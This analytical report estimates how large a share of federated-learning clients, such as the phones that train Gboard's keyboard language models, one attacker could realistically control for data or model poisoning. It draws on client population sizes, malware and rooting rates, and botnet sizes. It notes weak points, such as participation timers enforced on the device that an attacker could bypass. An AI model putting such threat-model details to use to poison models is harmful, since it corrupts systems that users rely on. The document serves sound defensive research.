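Shejwalkar and colleagues state their ceilings as percentages, but much of their argument is about effort: an attacker has to obtain phones, break into them and keep them hidden from malware scanners. Effort limits the number of phones that one attacker can hold. It doesn't limit the percentage in the same way, because the same number of phones is a large share of a small population and a tiny share of a large one. Across the populations in their table, the ceilings correspond to very different numbers of phones:

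| Population | 0.1% (data poisoning) | 0.01% (model poisoning) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | Less than 1 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 100 |
| 1 billion | 1 million | 100,000 |
| 10 billion | 10 million | 1 million |

The ceilings are too strict for small populations. In a population of 1,000, one user who deliberately types nonsense reaches the 0.1 percent limit for data poisoning, and one hacked phone is ten times the 0.01 percent limit for model poisoning. Two of the paper's three simulated populations, with 1,000 and 5,000 clients, are too small for 0.01 percent to equal even one client.

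The estimate of 0.1 percent is generous at the upper end of the range of client populations. The range extends to 10 billion clients, more than the number of people in the world, and one attacker would have to control 10 million phones to compromise 0.1 percent of them.

An attacker with 1,000 phones would exceed the data-poisoning ceiling in any population below 1 million, and the model-poisoning ceiling in any population below 10 million. The ceilings therefore make the most sense for an app as large as Gboard, and even there the relevant population is only the phones that train a given model. If 200,000 phones train the keyboard's model for a small language, 0.01 percent of them is 20 phones, which one person could own.

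## How many devices take part in deployed systems

Gboard has more than a billion installs, but the populations that Google reports for its individual models range from under 1 million phones to about 36 million. Because M is a share of one model's population, a given number of compromised phones is a much larger fraction than it would be of all installs.

### Typical sizes

Avent and colleagues list order-of-magnitude sizes for typical cross-device systems. The table shows these alongside figures for two Gboard models. Bonawitz and colleagues describe the first, a next-word model. Daly and colleagues trained the second, a Japanese language model, on the older, on-device system to compare that system with the new one.

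| Quantity | Typical range (2019) | Next-word model (2019) | Japanese model (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 1 million to 10 billion | Not given | 35.5 million |
| Devices per round | 50 to 5,000 | A few hundred | 6,500 |
| Rounds | 500 to 10,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Devices that ever contribute | 100,000 to 10 million | 1.5 million | 8.5 million |
| Training time | 1 to 10 days | 5 days | 38 days |

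Most phones in a large population never contribute to a given model. For the Japanese model, the server recorded 35.5 million phones that were charging and on wi-fi at some point during training, and 24 percent of them contributed. Another 20.5 million never received any work, and 6.5 million received some but never finished it. If compromised phones fail to contribute as often as honest ones, M is unaffected.

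The population for the next-word model is not reported, but Bonawitz and colleagues give figures for Google's whole system at the time. About 10 million phones were active each day across several apps, and up to 10,000 took part at once. The researchers had designed the server for populations of up to hundreds of millions of phones.

Cohorts have grown since then because Google now trains Gboard's language models with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one phone's data can affect the finished model. The method adds random noise to the combined updates, and the noise has less effect when the cohort is larger. The usual cohort is now 6,500 phones.

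### Gboard's separate populations

Google trains separate Gboard models for different combinations of language and country. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, estimate the population for 12 of these. They can't measure the populations exactly because phones keep joining and leaving. The estimates range from 830,000 phones for Portuguese in Portugal to 16.6 million for Portuguese in Brazil, with 2.4 million for British English, 3.2 million for German, 7.7 million for Indian English and 13 million for American English.

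*A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice* (McMahan, Xu and Zhang, 2024) lists another 8.9 million phones for Indonesian. These 13 populations add up to about 84 million phones, or 8 percent of a billion installs. The list leaves out many languages, and Japanese alone would add 35.5 million phones, but no single model is trained across all the populations.

Language explains only part of the gap, since the conditions for training also exclude many phones. Bonawitz and colleagues note that in some countries most people rarely have access to an unmetered network.

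The phone also needs suitable data. In Google's newer system, 17.8 million phones uploaded data for the Japanese model in about six days. Most of the other available phones had nothing eligible to upload.

The best-known illustration of how unrealistic the high fractions are comes from Shejwalkar and colleagues, who calculate from Gboard's installs that an attacker would have to hijack 250 million phones. With these populations, 25 percent is about 4 million phones for the Brazilian model and about 208,000 for the model in Portugal, so the illustration overstates the number needed by a factor of 60 in Brazil and 1,200 in Portugal. Their conclusion still holds, because either number would be enormous for one attacker.

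### Apple, Meta and current use

*Federated Evaluation and Tuning for On-Device Personalization* (Paulik, Seigel and colleagues, 2021) describes Apple's system. Apple first built it to adjust a few settings, such as how quickly a news app should discount a reader's old interests, and later extended it to train neural networks for the keyboard and voice activation. Each adjustment step for the news app used thousands of devices.

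Apple's conditions for taking part resemble Google's, including attestation, but the device's owner must also have opted in to Apple's data collection programme. The paper doesn't give the size of the population, so nobody outside Apple can calculate M from a number of compromised iPhones. Because of the opt-in, the number of iPhones in use would be too large a denominator.

Meta has reported a larger population than any of Gboard's. In *Papaya*, Huba, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) trained a next-word model on a population of around 100 million devices, with between 130 and 2,600 training at a time. They built the system to work without fixed rounds, so a phone can send its update whenever it finishes training.

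Of these systems, only Gboard's has clear evidence of current use. McMahan and colleagues report in a later revision of their paper that all of Gboard's federated language models used differential privacy by May 2025. Daly and colleagues describe the newer system as in production in 2026, and they used it to train an English model on 11.8 million uploads.

The evidence for Apple and Meta is older. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) lists both companies as having production systems, and mentions other uses at Google, including suggested replies in Android Messages and text selection on Android. *PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* (2024) describes a Meta system that gathers statistics from phones in one or a few rounds. That system does not train models, so it is weak evidence that Meta's 2021 training system is still running. Apple and Meta may well still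 train models on phones in 2026, but that is less certain than for Google.

### Eligibility and the attacker's share

The conditions for training shrink the population, but whether they also raise M depends on how the attacker gets the phones. Suppose a country has 10 million Gboard users, of whom only 1 million regularly charge their phones on wi-fi. Malware that infects 10,000 users at random would give the attacker about 1,000 eligible phones. M would be 0.1 percent, the same as if every phone were eligible.

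An attacker who owns 10,000 phones can keep all of them plugged in and on wi-fi, and M would then be about 1 percent. Strict conditions for participation therefore favour an attacker who owns the phones over one who relies on malware. Malware is at a further disadvantage if it mostly infects cheap or old phones that fail the memory and software requirements.

The older Gboard system favoured eligible phones that were available more often or when few others were, which could increase an attacker's share of contributors. In the Japanese model's population of 35.5 million phones, an attacker with 10,000 would control 0.03 percent. If all 10,000 contributed, they would make up 0.12 percent of the 8.5 million contributors, about four times the share.

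### Limits on repeat participation

A phone in one of Gboard's smaller populations can take part several times in training a given model. Xu and colleagues trained a Portuguese model on a population of 830,000 phones, using 530 rounds of at least 6,500 phones each. That is about 3.4 million contributions, or about four per phone on average. Avent and colleagues assume that a client will probably take part only once, which is reasonable for a very large population but wrong for these smaller ones.

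To keep any one phone from contributing too often, Google added a timer to the app. After taking part, a phone has to wait between two and six days, depending on the model, before it can take part again. The purpose is privacy, but the timer also restricts an attacker whose phones are always available. For each model, Xu and colleagues report the maximum number of times that one phone could have taken part. Dividing this maximum by the average shows how far the attacker's share of all contributions could exceed M:

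| Next-word model | Wait | Average contributions per phone | Maximum | Maximum / average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish in Spain | 6 days | 2.9 | 3 | 1.0 |
| Portuguese in Portugal | 2 days | 4.2 | 8 | 1.9 |
| Portuguese in Brazil | 6 days | 1.4 | 3 | 2.1 |
| American English | 2 days | 1.4 | 7 | 5.0 |
| Indian English | 4 days | 1.1 | 6 | 5.5 |

These averages are only approximate because each is the number of rounds times 6,500, divided by the estimated population. They suggest that an attacker with 0.1 percent of the phones could supply at most about 0.55 percent of the contributions to the Indian model and hardly more than 0.1 percent of the contributions to the Spanish model. Without a timer, the same phones could take part much more often.

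The timer runs on the phone, so an attacker who controls the training software might be able to bypass it, though one who only poisons the typed text cannot. The server would have trouble noticing, because phones take part anonymously. Apple and Meta also rely partly on the device to limit participation. Apple's devices choose at random among the available tasks, and Meta's keep their own record of past participation. Limits enforced on the device are therefore reliable against data poisoning but not necessarily against model poisoning.

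Google's newer system is less exposed to this problem because it uses every upload equally often. If 10,000 of the 17.8 million Japanese uploads came from an attacker, they would be 0.06 percent of the data sources.

Differential privacy removes another reason that an attacker's influence can differ from M. In the version that Xu and colleagues describe, the phone shrinks any update above a set size, and the server gives every update the same weight, however many sentences the phone trained on, so an attacker gains nothing by claiming to have more data than other users.

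### The same force in different populations

The table shows the compromised fraction of each population when an attacker controls 10,000 clients. The population in each row includes these clients, and all of them are usable, meaning they run the app, use the right language and qualify for training.

| Population | Example | Compromised fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | A small app | 10% |
| 830,000 | Gboard, Portuguese in Portugal | 1.2% |
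| 1 million | Bottom of the typical range | 1% |
| 10 million | Gboard, Spanish in Mexico | 0.1% |
| 35.5 million | Gboard, Japanese | 0.03% |
| 100 million | Meta's next-word model | 0.01% |
| 1 billion | Gboard's installs, if they all trained one model | 0.001% |

The fraction of compromised clients varies by a factor of 10,000, although the attacker is equally strong in every row. In the populations that Google has reported, the fraction ranges from 0.03 percent to 1.2 percent. Shejwalkar and colleagues propose a ceiling of 0.1 percent for data poisoning, and the attacker would reach that level in Mexico and twelve times that level in Portugal. At Meta, the attacker would only just reach their ceiling of 0.01 percent for model poisoning.

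A realistic estimate should therefore divide the number of usable clients one attacker could control by the model's client population. How many clients an attacker could control depends on infection rates and the price of devices.

### Small apps

A universal ceiling on the compromised fraction is hardest to defend for a population of 100,000, because 10,000 compromised clients would be 10% of it, the bottom of the range that papers on untargeted attacks assume. Those papers' assumptions are not obviously unrealistic for an app of this size, although their simulations were not designed to model one.

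It is unclear how many apps of this size use federated learning. The detailed descriptions of deployed systems come from Google, Apple and Meta. Avent and colleagues mention two smaller companies that were working on cross-device systems in 2019, doc.ai for medical research and Snips for voice activation, but do not give the number of devices in either system.

Small populations also make it very difficult for the operator to give a strong privacy guarantee. With 6,500 phones per round, a population of 100,000 would run out after about 15 rounds, so every phone would have to take part dozens of times over 1,000 rounds. Even in Portugal, with eight times as many phones, Xu and colleagues obtained their weakest guarantee. McMahan and colleagues later cut the usual cohort there to 3,000.

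Operators who want strong privacy therefore have a reason to avoid small populations, and larger populations also make poisoning harder. But a developer can still use a smaller cohort or accept a weaker guarantee, so this incentive does not set a lower limit on N.

### Regional concentration

Splitting a large app by language and country creates similar problems. If an attacker's 10,000 phones were spread across the 13 Gboard populations in proportion to their size, M would be about 0.012 percent in each. If all 10,000 were in Portugal, M would be 1.2 percent there, 100 times as large, and zero elsewhere.

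Compromised devices seem likely to be somewhat concentrated, because malware that spreads through an app in one language, or through phones that one local retailer sells, would mostly reach people whose keyboards train the same model. An average infection rate for all Android phones would not show this. The operator needs to know the largest share of devices that one attacker controls in each country or language.

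The operator can reduce the attacker's share by pooling populations. Google already does this in part. It trains separate Spanish models for Argentina and Mexico but a joint one for the other Latin American countries. If it also combined Portugal with Brazil, the attacker's 10,000 Portuguese phones would fall from 1.2 percent of the population to 0.06 percent. But Brazilian users would then outnumber Portuguese ones by 20 to 1, so the keyboard would probably suggest Brazilian phrases to users in Portugal.

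## How many phones are infected or rooted

Published estimates of how many phones carry malware or other unwanted apps range from 0.0009 percent to 24 percent. The studies come from different years and places, but most of the gap comes from differences in what the researchers counted as an infection and how long they watched each phone. None of the studies was designed to measure the share of phones that a single attacker controls, so an infection rate is only a starting point for estimating M.

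### Traces in network traffic

Malware usually contacts its operator's server, and the mobile network carries the traffic. In *The Core of the Matter*, Lever, Antonakakis and colleagues (2013) looked for such contacts in a major US carrier's records of domain lookups, the requests a phone sends to find the numerical address behind a name such as example.com. The records covered three separate weeks between April and June 2012. Of 380 million phones and tablets, 3,492 (about 0.0009 percent) had looked up a domain that served mobile malware.

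The search covered only 19 domains belonging to ten families of Android malware, so a phone with any other malware counted as clean. The 380 million is a sum of 21 daily counts, because the researchers couldn't recognise a phone from one day to the next. On an average day they saw about 18 million devices, of which 166 looked up one of the 19 domains. An infected phone that contacted its server once a week would have counted as infected on only one day in seven.

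About 8 percent of devices in the same records meet a looser definition of infection because they contacted at least one server with a history of malicious activity. That is roughly 9,000 times the share that looked up the 19 domains, but such contact is weak evidence of infection because one server can host many unrelated sites.

*Uncovering the Footprints of Malicious Traffic in Cellular Data Networks* (Raghuramu, Zang and Chuah) studied more than 2 million devices on a US carrier during one week in summer 2013. The carrier's security systems raised alerts for lookups of malicious domains and also for suspicious web requests, contact with known control servers, and apps that sent out the phone's identification number or location. Phones and tablets that triggered an alert made up 0.17 percent of devices, nearly 200 times the rate that Lever and colleagues had found. Among Android devices,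 the rate was 0.39 percent.

Part of this increase comes from counting milder problems. Among the 15 most widespread threats, trojans (malware that poses as a harmless app) affected 1,669 phones and tablets, leaks of private data 1,277, and adware 1,179. Trojans alone would give a rate of about 0.08 percent.

Nokia, which supplies malware detection to network operators, reported that 1.06 percent of mobile devices were infected in April 2016 (Nokia, 2016). The rate peaked at 1.35 percent that October in a survey of 100 million devices, according to Digital Trends' *A new report from Nokia warns infected smartphones are more common*. Nokia's detection system also monitors laptops (TelecomTV, *Nokia malware report reveals new all-time high in mobile device infections*), so these figures are hard to compare with rates for phones alone.

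### Looking at the apps themselves

Network studies miss malware that sends no traffic or uses an unfamiliar server. The alternative is to check which apps are on the phone. In *The Company You Keep*, Truong, Lagerspetz and colleagues (2013) did this through Carat, a battery-saving app that records which other apps are running. Between March and October 2013, they collected data from 55,278 Android devices and compared the apps with two lists of known malware. They found 154 devices (0.28 percent) with apps on one list and 144 (0.26 percent) with apps on the other.

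Only 13 devices appeared in both groups, so the similarity of the two rates does not confirm either one. Security companies disagreed about which apps were malware. Two of the most frequent matches on the second list, on 23 devices each, were a network-monitoring tool and Superuser, an app for managing a rooted phone (one whose user, or an attacker, has gained full administrative rights over the operating system). Up to a third of the "infected" devices on that list may therefore have been flagged only for a tool that the owner wanted.

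The result also depended heavily on the matching rule. Truong and colleagues required a match on developer key, app name and version number. When they matched on the key alone, about a third of all devices counted as infected, because some developers had signed both harmless and malicious apps with the same key. Even the strict rule failed for one Samsung settings app, which some scanners had once flagged and for which Samsung had reused a version number. The researchers excluded this app, which would have added 7,845 devices, or 14 percent of the sample.

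*How Did That Get In My Phone?* (Kotzias et al., 2020) reports the highest rates, using records from 12 million Android devices with a security company's antivirus app. Between June and September 2019, 10 to 24 percent of the devices encountered at least one unwanted app, depending on how many antivirus engines had to flag an app before it counted. Requiring two engines gives 24 percent, and requiring 14 gives 10 percent. The paper requires four, which gives 18.3 percent. It found that 11.2 percent of devices encountered malware and 11.1 percent encountered milder nuisances, such as aggressive advertising, with some devices encountering both.

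They regard these rates as conservative because they had scan results for only 13 percent of the app files in their data and treated the rest as harmless. But everyone in the sample had installed a security app, and the rates may be higher or lower among other phone owners.

| Method | Study | Sample | Place and date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain lookups | Lever and colleagues | About 18 million devices a day | US, 21 days in 2012 | 0.0009% |
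| Security alerts | Raghuramu and colleagues | Over 2 million devices | US, one week in 2013 | 0.17% |
| Traffic patterns | Nokia | 100 million devices | Four world regions, October 2016 | 1.35% |
| Lists of known malware | Truong and colleagues | 55,278 Android devices | Worldwide, seven months in 2013 | 0.26% and 0.28% |
| Antivirus records | Kotzias and colleagues | 12 million Android devices | Worldwide, four months in 2019 | 11.2% malware, 10–24% all unwanted apps |

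The rate in the last row depends heavily on the length of the study. Kotzias and colleagues counted a phone if it had an unwanted app at any time in four months, even if the owner removed it the same day. If every infection lasted a week and no phone had more than one, a rate of 11.2 percent over four months would mean only about 0.6 percent of phones were infected at any given moment. Real durations surely vary, but in this example two studies of the same phones could report rates almost 20 times apart.

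For federated learning, the relevant period is the time it takes to train a model. The Gboard models described earlier took 5 to 38 days, so the rate at one moment is probably closer to the relevant figure than a four-month total.

### Google's rates

Google has the broadest view of Android because its malware scanner, Play Protect, runs on more than 2 billion devices. It reports the share of them that have a potentially harmful application, or PHA, which is its term for malware and other apps that put users, their data or their devices at risk. Google's *Android Security & Privacy 2018 Year In Review* (2019) states that the average had stayed below 1 percent since measurements began in late 2014. For later years it gives more detail:

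| Year | All devices | Devices that used only Google Play | Devices that also installed apps from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Under 1% | 0.05% | 0.74% |
| 2017 | 0.56% | 0.08% | 0.80% |
| 2018 | 0.45% | 0.08% | 0.68% |

The scanner checks every app on the device, whatever its source. Phones without Google's services are common in China, and these figures leave them out. The omission probably matters little for Gboard, because such phones would have trouble passing Google's attestation.

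The rates have fallen partly because Google changed what it counts. It began to treat rooting tools and similar apps that people install on purpose as a separate group, and it no longer counts a flagged app towards the device rate if the owner dismissed a warning to install it. This makes sense for measuring how well Google protects people who want protection, but it leaves out some malware that owners installed despite the warning. Another change had the opposite effect. In 2018 Google added click fraud, in which an app secretly clicks on advertisements, and this raised the US rate from 0.4 to 0.5 percent.

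Even after these changes, eight of the ten most common PHAs in the United States were of little use for estimating how many phones were hijacked. Four were tools for rooting or bypassing other security settings, and four committed click fraud. The situation was worse in Indonesia, where several of the most common PHAs were preinstalled trojans.

Google has since moved to a different series, a chart in *Android ecosystem security* that shows a rolling 12-month rate for devices with PHAs from Google Play and runs from 2019 to 2024. According to Google's change log, the numbers exclude click fraud from January 2019 onwards, and in October 2020 the company dropped the separate line for devices that also install apps from elsewhere. Those devices had a rate eight times as high as the others in 2018. The newer series therefore can't be used to determine whether the overall rate of 0.45 percent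 has risen or fallen.

Other recent data don't show how many phones are infected. Kaspersky's *IT threat evolution in Q2 2026. Mobile statistics* counts more than 1.99 million attacks that its products blocked on mobile devices in three months, which reveals little about how many phones stayed infected. Taylor, in *2025 Mobile Security Roundup*, reports medium or high threats on 6.87 percent of devices scanned with software from the security company Certo in 2025, up from 6.26 percent a year earlier. But people tend to run an anti-spyware scan when they already suspect something, so a high rate is unsurprising.

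### Rooted phones

Root access is one way to gain the control that model poisoning requires, so the share of rooted phones might be a better guide to M than the share with malware. Zimperium's *Catch Me If You Can* (2025) found that 1 in 400 Android devices (0.25 percent) among the security company's customers was rooted. The rate for iPhones, where the equivalent is called jailbreaking, was 1 in 2,500 (0.04 percent).

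Zimperium's customers are mostly businesses, and employers often forbid rooting, so its rate could be lower than the general public's. Certo's consumer data show a similar rate for Android but not for iPhones. Taylor reports that 0.28 percent of the Android devices Certo scanned were rooted in 2025, twice the share in 2023, while 0.67 percent of the iPhones were jailbroken. Android phones were about six times as likely as iPhones to be rooted or jailbroken in Zimperium's data but less than half as likely in Certo's, so the choice of customers evidently has a large effect.

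The largest sample comes from another security company, Talsec, whose *Apps Security Threats Report 2025* (2025) covers 366 million devices that ran at least one of about 5,000 apps containing its protection software. For Android and iOS combined, the rate of rooting or jailbreaking ranges from 0.023 percent in Latin America to 0.294 percent in North America, with 0.092 percent in Europe.

Verimatrix, which also sells app protection, gives an undated worldwide rate of 3.6 percent of Android devices. This is more than ten times the other figures and should carry little weight unless the company explains its method.

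All of these companies sell protection against modified phones. Independent figures are scarce, and they also come from unrepresentative samples. For *An Analysis of Pre-installed Android Software*, Gamba and colleagues (2019) asked volunteers to install an app that uploaded their phones' pre-installed software. They excluded 321 handsets as potentially rooted. Kotzias and colleagues put the study at about 2,700 devices, so the excluded handsets would be roughly a tenth of those offered. People who volunteer for such a study are probably much more likely than most to have rooted their phones, and the researchers deliberately used a broad test for rooting that included the owner's own answer.

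A rooting rate of 0.1 to 0.3 percent looks reasonable for ordinary Android users, but these are mostly hobbyists. Zimperium describes rooting as increasingly the domain of power users. Guardsquare's *The Role of Root Detection in Your Mobile Application Threat Model*, which draws on data from more than 80 million devices, finds that root access rarely goes together with high-risk behaviour. An owner who roots a phone gains control over only one client, so a thousand such owners matter for M only if they act together or if one attacker gets into their phones.

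Few phones are likely to be both rooted and infected. Zimperium reports that malware attacks were 3.5 times as frequent on rooted devices as on others. If the same ratio held for infections, and 0.45 percent of ordinary phones had a PHA, about 1.6 percent of rooted phones would have one. If 0.25 percent of phones were rooted, the overlap would be 0.004 percent of all phones, or about 1,400 in the Japanese Gboard population of 35.5 million. This estimate combines figures from different samples, so it could easily be several times too high or too low.

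Talsec also measures hooking, which is injecting code into a running app to watch or change what it does. This is closer to what a model poisoner needs. Rates ranged from 0.008 percent in Latin America to 0.202 percent in North America. Talsec attributes the North American rate partly to security professionals testing apps. The figures cover apps that include Talsec's software, and attackers can often make money by targeting those apps. The figures show that running apps are altered on real phones at rates similar to rooting, but not how many of those phones the same person controls.

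Attestation is also supposed to keep rooted phones out of training, but it doesn't always detect them. Zimperium notes that the most popular rooting tools can hide from such checks and that their developers update them constantly.

### From infection to control

To get from an infection rate to M, three quantities have to be multiplied:

M ≈ p × s × a

Here p is the share of phones in the training population that carry malware, s is the share of those infected phones that one attacker controls, and a is the share of that attacker's phones on which the malware can tamper with the target app's data or training. The formula assumes that infected phones are as likely as others to have the app and qualify for training.

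Google's 0.45 percent is a reasonable value for p, though probably a little high for phones that qualify for training. Gboard's training requires a recent version of Android, and in 2018 the rate was 0.18 percent on Android 9, the newest version, and 0.65 percent on Android 5. Google attributes the difference to better protection against apps that try to gain extra privileges and resist removal.

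Rates also vary by country. At Google's 2018 national rates, the Gboard populations that Xu and colleagues estimated would include about 65,000 phones with a PHA for American English, 50,000 for Indian English and 38,000 for Brazilian Portuguese. These are totals for all operators, and the American total includes many phones that had only a rooting tool or a click-fraud app.

Many criminals compete for phones, but the data from Kotzias and colleagues don't support the assumption that this makes s tiny. One malware family, Necro, turned up on 680,000 devices, which is 5.6 percent of their sample and about half of the devices that encountered malware. It had reached popular apps, including the document scanner CamScanner, through an advertising SDK. A family doesn't necessarily have a single operator, since criminals sell and copy code, but a component that spreads through one supplier could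 well have one owner.

If 0.45 percent of phones carry malware, an attacker needs to control 22 percent of the infected phones to reach the 0.1 percent ceiling for data poisoning, and 2.2 percent to reach the 0.01 percent ceiling for model poisoning. Necro's share of infected phones was well above both, so competition among criminals is not enough to keep M below these ceilings.

The stronger limit is a, because Android normally isolates apps from each other, which keeps malware away from the keyboard's data and training. Spyware may get further. RadzaRat, a trojan that Certo found in November 2025, records every keystroke, but recording keystrokes doesn't change what the keyboard learns.

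Few malicious apps seem to have the deeper access that model poisoning needs. In 2018, PHAs made up 0.92 percent of installations from outside Google Play. Apps that Google classified as privilege escalation, which break out of the normal limits, made up 0.02 percent of those installations, or about 2 percent of the harmful ones. Multiplying 0.45 percent by 2 percent gives 0.009 percent of phones for all operators together, so an attacker with half of those phones would have an M of 0.0045 percent.

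That calculation probably understates the danger, because apps in Google's other categories can also have deep access, especially if they came with the phone. Kotzias and colleagues found a higher rate for a single malware family, Triada, which *XFED* cites as a precedent. It was on 29,000 devices, or 0.24 percent of their sample, and they describe it as a rootkit, a type of malware that works with administrative rights. If one operator had controlled all those phones and could have used them for training, M would have been 24 times the ceiling for model poisoning.

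The Triada figure would be lower in practice because it counts every device that had the malware at some point in four months, many of those phones may not have met the conditions for training, and a phone with altered system software might fail attestation. Even so, 0.24 percent is more than fifty times 0.0045 percent. Infection data make it look very implausible that ordinary malware could compromise 20 percent of a large keyboard app's clients for model poisoning, but they can't show whether the right ceiling is 0.01 percent or 0.1 percent.

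### What the scanners miss

All these rates leave out malware that nobody has recognised yet. When Certo tested RadzaRat, none of 66 security products flagged it, although its code was openly available online.

The study by Truong and colleagues allows a rough estimate of how many infections a scanner might miss. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by making two catches and counting the animals that appear in both. Applied to the two malware lists, the same method gives 154 × 144 / 13, or about 1,700 infected devices, which is 3 percent of the sample and about ten times what either list found. The method assumes that the lists are independent samples of the same population, but the companies disagreed about what counts as malware, which makes the estimate too high, and copied one another's verdicts, which makes it too low. The 3 percent figure is therefore more useful as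 an indication of how uncertain the total is than as an infection rate.

An attacker who wants to poison a model has more reason to stay hidden than the operators of most known malware. Victims or advertisers eventually notice click fraud and unwanted advertisements, but they would not notice a phone that sends a slightly wrong update once every few days. Past infection rates are weak evidence of how many phones such an attacker could control, because they come largely from malware that was detected.

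### Malware that comes with the phone

In Brazil, four of the ten most common PHAs in 2018 came pre-installed on phones from a single manufacturer. An attacker has to deceive only one company in the supply chain to get a harmful app pre-installed. Google notes that such an app can reach hundreds of thousands of users even on a less popular phone model, and that it often has more privileged access than an app the user installs.

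Google now scans the system software of every new phone model before certifying it to run Google's services. In the programme's first calendar year, the scans stopped 242 versions that contained PHAs. Uncertified phones are not scanned, but they are also less likely to pass attestation. Pre-installed malware is therefore a smaller threat to Gboard than to an app that accepts any Android phone.

Pre-installed malware could still produce the regional concentration described earlier. If shops in Portugal sold 100,000 phones with the same hidden malware, and a tenth of them took part in Gboard's training, the attacker would have the 10,000 clients that make up 1.2 percent of the client population there.

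## The largest known networks of hijacked devices

The largest known networks of hijacked Android devices had about 10 million devices each. Google counted more than 3 billion active Android devices in 2021, so 10 million is about 0.3 percent of the total. That is about three times the ceiling that Shejwalkar and colleagues propose for data poisoning. But many of the hijacked devices were TV boxes, which don't train phone keyboards, and on many others the operator could do little more than relay internet traffic.

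The size of a botnet comes closer to M than an infection rate does, because it counts only one operator's devices.

### TV boxes with a backdoor

Google's *We're taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025) puts the botnet at over 10 million devices, mostly TV boxes. The devices ran the open-source version of Android, which manufacturers can use without Google's certification or security software. Criminals installed malware on the devices before they were sold and used them mainly for advertising fraud.

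Claremont Graduate University's *BADBOX 2.0 Case Study* (2025) describes two other routes of infection. Some devices downloaded the backdoor when their owners first switched them on, and other owners installed it along with apps from unofficial stores. The operators could then install any app and run any code, which is far more control than advertising fraud requires.

The 10 million figure is rough. In January 2025, six months before Google's announcement, researchers had estimated only that the botnet exceeded 1 million devices. It may have grown, or Google may have been able to see more of it. Several criminal groups also used BADBOX 2.0 together, so no single group may have been able to command every device.

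Google sued 25 unidentified defendants in July 2025, but the lawsuit did not end the botnet. In January 2026, KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that Google and the FBI were still looking for the people behind it. By then, the operators of another botnet, Kimwolf, had apparently gained access to the first botnet's control panel.

The XCPE botnet was smaller, with more than 1.3 million set-top boxes by Google's count. Google's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (2026) attributes it with high confidence to Videostrong, a maker of Android devices. Videostrong built the backdoor itself and sold access to other criminals, who loaded their own malware onto the boxes. IntelFusions' *Google takes down TV box maker's 1.3 million-device botnet* (2026) reports that the backdoor was also found in telehealth devices, karaoke machines and digital signs.

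Google had certified these boxes. The malicious code loaded only after a box's first start-up, so Google's tests missed it (Arntz, 2026, *A hidden backdoor put 1.3 million set-top boxes to work for criminals*). The backdoor ran with system privileges, could switch off Play Protect, and reinstalled itself if the owner removed it (Zorz, 2026, *Google disrupts XCPE botnet, bans the company behind it*). Google and its partners cut off the control servers in late October 2026, and Google banned Videostrong from making certified devices.

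Kimwolf also consisted mainly of TV boxes, with some tablets. XLab's *Kimwolf Exposed* estimates that it had more than 1.8 million devices in December 2025. SecurityWeek's *Kimwolf Android Botnet Grows Through Residential Proxy Networks* gives a later figure of over 2 million from the security company Synthient. Kimwolf's operators could relay traffic through the devices, run commands, read and write files, and flood websites with requests.

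According to Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, the group moved from other household devices to Android TV boxes around August 2025. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that in March 2026, authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany dismantled the infrastructure of four botnets, including Kimwolf, that had together compromised more than 3 million devices.

### Proxy networks

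A residential proxy network sells access to home internet connections. Customers send their traffic through someone else's phone, computer or TV box, called an exit node, so that it seems to come from that person's home. Some owners agree to this for a small payment, but many don't know it is happening.

IPIDEA built much of its network through SDKs. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Disrupts IPIDEA Proxy Network*, the network's operators paid app developers, usually per download, to include a component that turned the user's device into an exit node. Google found more than 600 Android apps that contacted IPIDEA's servers. The SDKs were also available for iPhones, Windows computers and some smart TVs.

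Google's *Here's how we disrupted a massive, malicious proxy network* (2026) describes the size of IPIDEA only as "millions of computers and phones". Android Central's *Google takes down an invisible network* reports more exactly that the action in January 2026 freed about nine million Android devices. That is probably the best available figure for Android, but it doesn't separate phones from TV boxes.

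NetNut worked similarly, with SDKs for smart TVs and streaming boxes. Google (2026) estimates that it had at least 2 million devices worldwide, though some may not have run Android. Google acted against the network with the FBI and other partners in July 2026.

### An earlier phone botnet

The closest precedent for a large botnet of phones dates from 2016, when the security company Check Point reported that Yingmob, a Chinese advertising firm, controlled about 10 million Android devices through malware called HummingBad. The malware tried to gain root access to each phone and then earned money from fraudulent advertising and app installations.

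Google had announced 1.4 billion active Android devices in 2015, so HummingBad's share was about 0.7 percent. If its operator had rooted one in seventy of the infected phones, the rooted phones would have made up 0.01 percent of all Android devices, the ceiling for model poisoning. However, most of the infected phones ran versions of Android at least two years old, and such phones are the least likely to meet a requirement for recent software.

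The table divides the 2025 and 2026 figures by 3 billion.

| Network | Devices | Share of Android devices | Main type | Route | Control | Known course |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BADBOX 2.0 | Over 10 million | 0.33% | Uncertified TV boxes | Mostly pre-installed | Any code | Lawsuit in July 2025, still active in 2026 |
| IPIDEA | About 9 million | 0.30% | Mixed, including phones | SDKs and other malware | Mostly relaying | Disrupted in January 2026, then recovered |
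| NetNut | At least 2 million | 0.07% | TVs and streaming boxes | SDKs and other malware | Mostly relaying | Disrupted in July 2026 |
| Kimwolf | Over 1.8 million | 0.06% | TV boxes | Home networks | Commands and files | August 2025 to March 2026 |
| XCPE | Over 1.3 million | 0.04% | Certified TV boxes | Manufacturer | System privileges | At least late 2024 to October 2026 |
| HummingBad | About 10 million | 0.7% of 1.4 billion | Phones | Malicious downloads | Root access on some | Exposed in 2016 |

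All six exceed 0.01 percent, and three exceed 0.1 percent. The denominator is several years old, but a somewhat larger one would change little. If there were 4 billion devices, BADBOX 2.0 would still equal 0.25 percent of them. A more serious problem is that Google's count comes from its app store and so leaves out uncertified devices. The BADBOX percentage thus compares two sizes rather than giving a share of the 3 billion.

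### Addresses and devices

Researchers outside a botnet usually count internet addresses because they can't see the devices behind them. XLab took over one of Kimwolf's control domains and recorded about 2.7 million addresses over three days in December 2025, but no more than 1.83 million on any one day. Home internet providers change their customers' addresses, so the three-day total counted some devices more than once.

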